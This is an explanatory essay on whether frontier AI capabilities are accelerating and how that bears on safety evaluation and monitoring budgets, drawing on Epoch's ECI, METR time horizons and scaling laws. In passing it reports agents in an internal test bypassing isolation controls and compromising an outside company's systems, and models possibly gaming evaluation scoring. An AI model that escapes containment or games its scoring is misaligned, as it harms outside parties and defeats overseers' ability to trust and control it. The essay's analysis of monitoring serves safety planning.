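# Are frontier AI capabilities growing nonlinearly, and what would that mean for safety monitoring budgets?

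## The claim, and what a safety monitoring budget pays for

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Developers, government institutes and non-profit groups test these models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and monitor what they do in use. A safety monitoring budget pays for this work. A common argument is that the abilities of frontier models are growing at an accelerating rate, so spending on safety has to accelerate too.

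OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes capabilities as "rapidly accelerating" and adds that the ability to understand, align and secure the models "must stay ahead". The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) makes the policy version of this claim in its title. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports more modestly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. That could be true without any acceleration, since steady progress can also outpace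 institutions that change slowly.

### Faster with compute, or faster with time

"Accelerating" can describe how AI capability grows relative to computing power or relative to time. On the compute reading, each further unit of computing power adds more capability than the last one did. On the calendar reading, capability rises faster this year than it did last year, whatever the cause. The calendar reading bears more directly on budgets, because budgets cover fixed periods of time, but people often defend it with evidence about compute.

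Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Because compute grows exponentially, either reading can hold without the other. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, split the forecasting problem into how much compute there will be and how it will turn into capability. They consider the first question more tractable.

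In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that a model's intelligence is roughly the log of the resources used to train and run it. If capability follows the log of compute, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 brings the same gain as going from 10 to 100. The compute reading is then false, because each extra chip adds less than the one before. But if compute grows exponentially, as $C(t) = C_0 e^{gt}$, capability is $a \ln C(t) = a \ln C_0 + agt$, which rises by the same amount every year despite the diminishing returns to compute.

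A milder case separates the readings completely. Suppose capability grows with the square root of compute, so that quadrupling compute doubles capability. Returns still diminish, but if compute quadruples every year, capability doubles every year and the yearly gain keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes rather than measures a relation of this kind for research, with compute doubling every six months and the research capacity it supports doubling every year.

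Conversely, progress over time could slow even as capability responded more and more strongly to compute, if chips, electricity or money ran short. Epoch AI finds that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Better algorithms weaken the link further, because they get more capability out of the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon (plausible range 31% to 71%) and compute for the rest. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. Some researchers therefore combine both kinds of gain into effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply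 the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds a fixed amount per unit of time. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor per unit of time, so its doubling time is constant. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Nonlinear" covers every pattern except linear growth, including slowdowns, so it is a poor basis for setting a budget.

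The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the main cases with one equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is some measure of capability, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $r$ fixes how far present capability feeds back into further progress. At $r = 0$ there is no feedback and growth is linear. At $r = 1$ the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. Values in between give curves that are steeper than a line and shallower than an exponential. Above 1 the growth is superexponential, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. With $r = 2$, for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the last: if the first takes six months, the next takes three, the one after that six weeks, and infinitely many of them fit into a single year.

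Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. Some limit would take over first, and the curve might flatten into an S. He also shows that superexponential growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. If the speed of progress is $A \log A$, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. A planner facing this curve would have a trend that keeps getting worse, rather than the deadline implied by the $r = 2$ curve.

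AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives two forecasters' probabilities of superexponential growth in time horizons, 45% and 40%, and both considered exponential growth about as likely. These estimates don't include the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters reasoned that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

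An example with invented dates shows how much depends on the units.

| Months since start | Time horizon in hours | Hours gained since the previous date | Doublings since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The same models show accelerating progress when measured in hours, with gains of 1, then 2, then 4, but steady progress when measured in doublings, with one every six months. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 4 to 8. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a scale, linear growth flattens out, and superexponential growth still bends upward. If the horizon had instead reached 2 hours at month 6, 4 hours at month 10 and 8 hours at month 12, the curve would bend upward on either scale.

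Much of the disagreement about acceleration comes from this choice of measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling time of seven months and concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is right, since $2^{12/7}$ is about 3.3, but it describes the length of the tasks that models can complete. Whether a model that can complete three-hour tasks is three times as capable as one that can complete one-hour tasks depends on how capability is defined, which data can't settle. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates from many separate tests, has risen linearly since late 2024. Progress over the same two years can therefore be exponential by one measure and linear by another.

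### Where the numbers come from

Most capability figures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers give to many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists their drawbacks. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities. Strong models soon score near the top, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them (researchers call this saturation). Researchers can compare two models directly only if both have been run on the same benchmark, and often they haven't. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires some method of linking benchmarks.

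The compute axis has also become harder to interpret. Developers first train a language model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, they then have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers train reasoning models in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. This longer reasoning uses computing power every time the model runs, which a chart of training compute leaves out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute when answering all arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to credit any one of them with what followed.

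### What the money buys

A safety monitoring budget covers evaluation, meaning planned tests of what a model can or tends to do, and monitoring, meaning continuing review of what models do in use, in training or inside the developer. Evaluation starts with building tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the developer then has to keep improving them, because an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. Harder tests also tend to be longer, and foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate.

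Running the tests is a separate cost. The non-profit METR, which publishes the time-horizon figures, describes the process fairly fully in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff set up access to the model, choose the software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they launch six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

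Expert labour is an additional cost. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it while being timed. This gets difficult for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

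Developers have reason to pay for monitoring of models in public use because tests before release do not catch everything. Researchers at OpenAI argue that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of ways people use it. Models in internal use need monitoring too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a long-running model saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations, and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action before it restored limited use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts another case, in which agents in an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most settings,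 including every internal deployment in which the model can use tools, and tracks signs of misconduct during reinforcement learning. Much of the spending is on computing power rather than wages. Altman, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, said that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems.

It is also easy to leave outside assessment and the work of acting on results out of a budget. Outside assessors need paying, and they take up the developer's time, because somebody has to arrange secure access to an unreleased model and help when it malfunctions. As for acting on results, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers, and says its stricter requirements slow releases. Those reviews take senior people's time, and the delay also costs money.

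Developers pay for most of the work that needs access to their own systems, such as monitoring training runs. Governments fund bodies like AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI wants public institutions to do more of the testing before release and to support independent assessments. Non-profits fill some of the remaining gaps, within their means. METR warns that it may skip releases entirely because of limited capacity. In spring 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

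The shape of growth could affect each of these items differently. If a test stops being useful after a certain number of doublings, steady exponential growth would require new tests at a steady rate, and only superexponential growth would shorten the gap between them. The cost of timing experts might depend on task length instead. One attempt at an eight-hour task takes eight times as much paid work as one attempt at a one-hour task, so this cost could rise steeply even if the doubling time stays constant. The cost of running tests may depend on how many models come out and how long each run lasts. Monitoring of public use might grow with the number of users, and monitoring of internal agents and training runs with the amount of work developers give them, which need not track capability at all. Outside assessors could get larger and more frequent requests. Faster growth might give the staff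 who decide how to respond to bad results less time for each decision, even if the number of decisions stays the same.

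## Choosing a measure of capability

Tying a budget to capability requires a numerical measure of capability. Most claims about the pace of progress use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. Both are based on a statistical model that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI starts from the idea that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI writes this as

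$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which testers call its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark of pass-or-fail questions, that score is the model's chance of success on a typical question.

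Nobody can observe these three quantities directly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated them by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. If an easy benchmark covers an old model and an intermediate one, and a hard benchmark covers the intermediate model and a new one, researchers can compare the old model with the new one even though no benchmark covers both. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

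A benchmark's slope affects how quickly scores rise with ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates similar models well, but models approach its maximum score sooner. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

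The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so its result stays the same if you add the same constant to both, or double both and halve every slope. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper. Epoch AI now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. It has also replaced the paper's simple fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a 90% range for every model except those two anchors. Because Epoch AI refits all the data together, a model's score can shift when it adds results for other models. A budget rule that refers to an ECI score should therefore record the score's date.

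The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. It also reduces each model to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall ability predicted. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a model with a mediocre score could still be unusually good at breaking into computers. Developers can also inflate their models' scores by training towards particular benchmarks.

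Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. It uses the same method with a mixture of internal and external benchmarks, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI because they lack the internal results. Even when METR staff got deep access to study the pace of Anthropic's AI R&D, the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

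### The time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The first version of the task suite, used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks from three collections: RE-Bench, HCAST, and SWAA, a set of very short software tasks. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks.

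METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. This is Epoch AI's equation with the logarithm of task length replacing estimated difficulty.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, both chosen for illustration, its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. Since $2^{2.31}$ is about 5, that is about a fifth of the length. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at roughly five minutes.

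Real models can show an even wider spread. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for the model was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4.

Which success rate to use depends on the danger. An attacker may be able to run a model many times and keep the one success, so the relevant warning is the horizon at a 50% or lower success rate. A developer who wants a model to replace a human reviewer needs reliability well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

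A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, not its chance of solving each one. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### Running out of hard tasks

To fit the curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best models failed, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year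 of progress at the pace usually read off METR's chart, one doubling every four months.

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its time-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. It had just added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

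Because of how the curve is fitted, a model can also get a lower score for being more reliable on short tasks. Gregory Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would fall by about a quarter if the data were edited so that it passed every short task it had failed. The better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

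In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update with a newer suite whose tasks should take people far longer than those in the old one. The 16-hour warning was about the old suite and needs checking before anyone applies it to the new one. The human times for the long new tasks are estimates, though, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

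METR also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result suggests that developers still need to budget for people to design their safety tests.

### Criticisms of METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He calls the tasks contrived and says that METR took its human completion times from a very small, biased sample of its authors' peers. METR had already conceded much of the point about realism. Its original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited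 resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

METR mostly replies that people read too much into the chart. It defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knows the project may need much less time. It also reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. It also points out that most of the contractors in its human sample attended leading universities. This addresses doubts about their competence, but Witkin objected to how few they were and how METR found them.

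ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. I would therefore put little weight on whether a model's horizon is 8 or 16 hours, and more on how fast horizons double.

 

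If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the estimated doubling time could be wrong. This possible bias has not been tested because the data needed to check it are not public.

Task length is also an inconsistent measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

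The sharpest challenge comes from records of real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap comes from the units, since an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would still be three to four times as long.

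Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the success rate of the company's agents at 46% in October 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of task, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

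Lewis argues that even if all these measurements were accurate, they couldn't settle whether AI is accelerating, because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. We would need a unit of capability with the same property to say that capability rose faster this year than last.

Epoch AI disagrees, at least in theory. Its FAQ describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the choice of the logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%, while on a straight line it would count about 1.7 times as much. He points out that a straight line clipped at both ends fits Epoch AI's data about as well as the logistic curve. If each benchmark can have its own curve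 shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

Lewis has a different objection to the time horizon. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measure capability directly, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but it also turns the exponential growth into a straight line. Lewis suspects the growth looks exponential mostly because people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder for them.

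The tests also change along with the models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's suite changes in a similar way between its very short tasks and its longer ones. If newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could look like a speed-up on both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it makes agreement between the ECI and the time horizon weaker confirmation of a speed-up than it appears.

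A budget-setter could reply that none of this matters much, because a budget needs only a unit tied to a decision or a cost. That is true for costs. If METR pays people by the hour to attempt tasks, hours are the right unit for that bill, however well they measure intelligence. It is also true for danger thresholds, because a model that crosses a threshold on one scale crosses it on the same date on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order.

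Forecasts depend on the scale used to measure capability. In an invented example, the time horizon has risen from 8 hours to 16 in four months, and a developer wants new safeguards in place before it reaches 64 hours. The developer has eight months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, but two years if it keeps gaining eight hours every four months. Both forecasts extend a straight line through the same data, one on a logarithmic scale and the other in plain hours. The developer can choose between them by checking which scale has given better predictions so far, though that scale could still fail when conditions change.

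Lewis's conclusion is close to the budget-setter's position. He recommends replacing questions about general capability with specific ones, such as how many security incidents AI causes, and regards economic indicators as the least bad summary. METR has also tried a measure in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure could help track whether AI is taking over AI research, but the results come from a single project and don't show the cost of making a model safe.

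### Matching the measure to the budget question

| Budget question | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When will a test need replacing? | ECI, set against the test's difficulty and slope | Difficulty is least certain for the newest tests |
| How many paid hours will it take to time people on new tasks? | 50% time horizon, in hours | Wide error bars near the top of the suite |
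| Has a model gained enough since its last evaluation to need another? | ECI, or a developer's own version for unreleased models | Outsiders can't check an internal index |
| How far can staff rely on agents in internal work? | Success rates on the developer's real tasks | Only the developer has the full data |
| Is a model close to a particular danger? | Tests of that specific ability | Few models have comparable results |

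The ECI can be used to estimate roughly how often tests need replacing. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, scores on a test as steep as ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% in fewer than three doublings, while the same rise takes about seven on a test as shallow as WeirdML. A developer that buys only steep tests gets finer comparisons between similar models but has to replace the tests more than twice as often as shallow ones.

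A general index is a poor substitute for a direct test of a particular danger. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI for single domains. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' abilities. They can show that a model is unusually strong in one field, provided that the benchmarks in that field test something close to the danger in question.

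OpenAI has proposed another measure for comparing developers, perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare because developers choose and divide up text differently. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although they came out almost three years apart. A safety budget tied to perplexity would have barely changed over that period, even though reasoning models arrived during it.

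## Does capability rise faster and faster with more compute?

By the oldest measure of progress in language models, each extra unit of compute brings less than the one before. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and score its predictions with a number called the loss. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

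$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, split in the best way between a larger model and more training, and $C_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

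The table applies the formula with the constant that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. A petaflop-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Fall since the previous row | Fall per extra petaflop-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 0.00026 |

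Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but they expected the curve to flatten eventually. Later versions of the law include this flattening. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the form $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. It also warns that the slope differs between settings, so a scaling law is a local description and may fail far outside the range it was fitted to.

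Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this left models with too little training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this let developers reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times less for one on the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. But the new scaling law had the same general shape as the old one, with each equal reduction in loss requiring a larger multiple of compute.

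Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, though. Nobody can tell from a fall in loss from 2.4 to 2.1 whether a model has learned to break into a computer. The case for sudden gains starts from this gap between loss and capability.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On the tasks they identified, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. It also cites a warning from Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear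 abruptly too. If so, a safety team could not rely on tests of smaller models to predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, passes 3% of the questions. At 70% per digit it passes 17%, at 90% it passes 59%, and at 99% it passes 95%. The underlying skill may have improved steadily, but the pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's team still allowed that some real discontinuities could exist.

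Even an average score over many questions can seem to leap, because it follows an S-shaped curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the best benchmark scores that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. Its fitted curves rise with the logarithm of compute and then level off. Suppose that every tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On a benchmark with a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, four tenfold rises could take the score from 1.5% to 11%, then to 50%, 89% and 98.5%. Someone watching only this benchmark would report a breakthrough in the middle and a stall at the end, even though the ECI rose by 10 points each time.

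Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't explain every jump in capability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams. It replaced right-or-wrong marks with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. On both measures, models still began to improve only after their loss fell below a threshold.

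Chance in training also affects what a model can do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned to add numbers in training runs with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. Even on a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, the models fell into separate clusters, with few in between. A developer that can afford only one run of its largest model can't average out this variation, so an ability could appear suddenly in that run even if the trend across many runs would have been smooth.

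*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The results in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* are also consistent with a sudden transition, but the paper covered too few models to be conclusive. There is therefore decent evidence for real jumps, but much of it comes from small models or narrow tasks. It gives much more reason to expect surprises in particular abilities than a leap in general capability.

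*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. A safety team can use both scores. If an attack works only when every step works, the pass rate is the right measure of the danger. But the model in the arithmetic example was already getting half the digits right when its pass rate was 3%, which is easy to mistake for no ability at all. Paying for tests that award partial credit gives the team earlier warning.

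### Small errors in long tasks

The arithmetic of multi-digit answers also supports a more ambitious argument, that small gains in accuracy bring large and growing gains in the length of task a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which the model completes each step correctly with probability $p$. It completes $t$ steps in a row with probability $p^t$. Setting that equal to 0.5 gives the task length at which the model succeeds half the time:

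$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the task length. On a benchmark made of single steps, going from 99.5% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, but it lets the model finish tasks five times as long. Task length can double at regular intervals even while the gains in accuracy shrink. It goes from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8 as accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%.

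The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test how far real models depart from these assumptions. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model only had to keep doing this without making a mistake, since the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

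All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written-out reasoning. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more wrong answers, the models made more errors later. Larger models had this weakness too, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

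Reasoning made an even bigger difference when models had to do many additions in a single turn. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six at 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 did 2,176 with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate on each addition and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for GPT-5 doing 18 times as many additions.

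Realistic tasks fit the formula less well. If the chance of error is constant, a model's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5 is 0.32. In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, it was only about a tenth. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a model may fail one because it lacks a skill, however carefully it works. Models working on real projects can also test their output and fix it, which the formula does not allow for.

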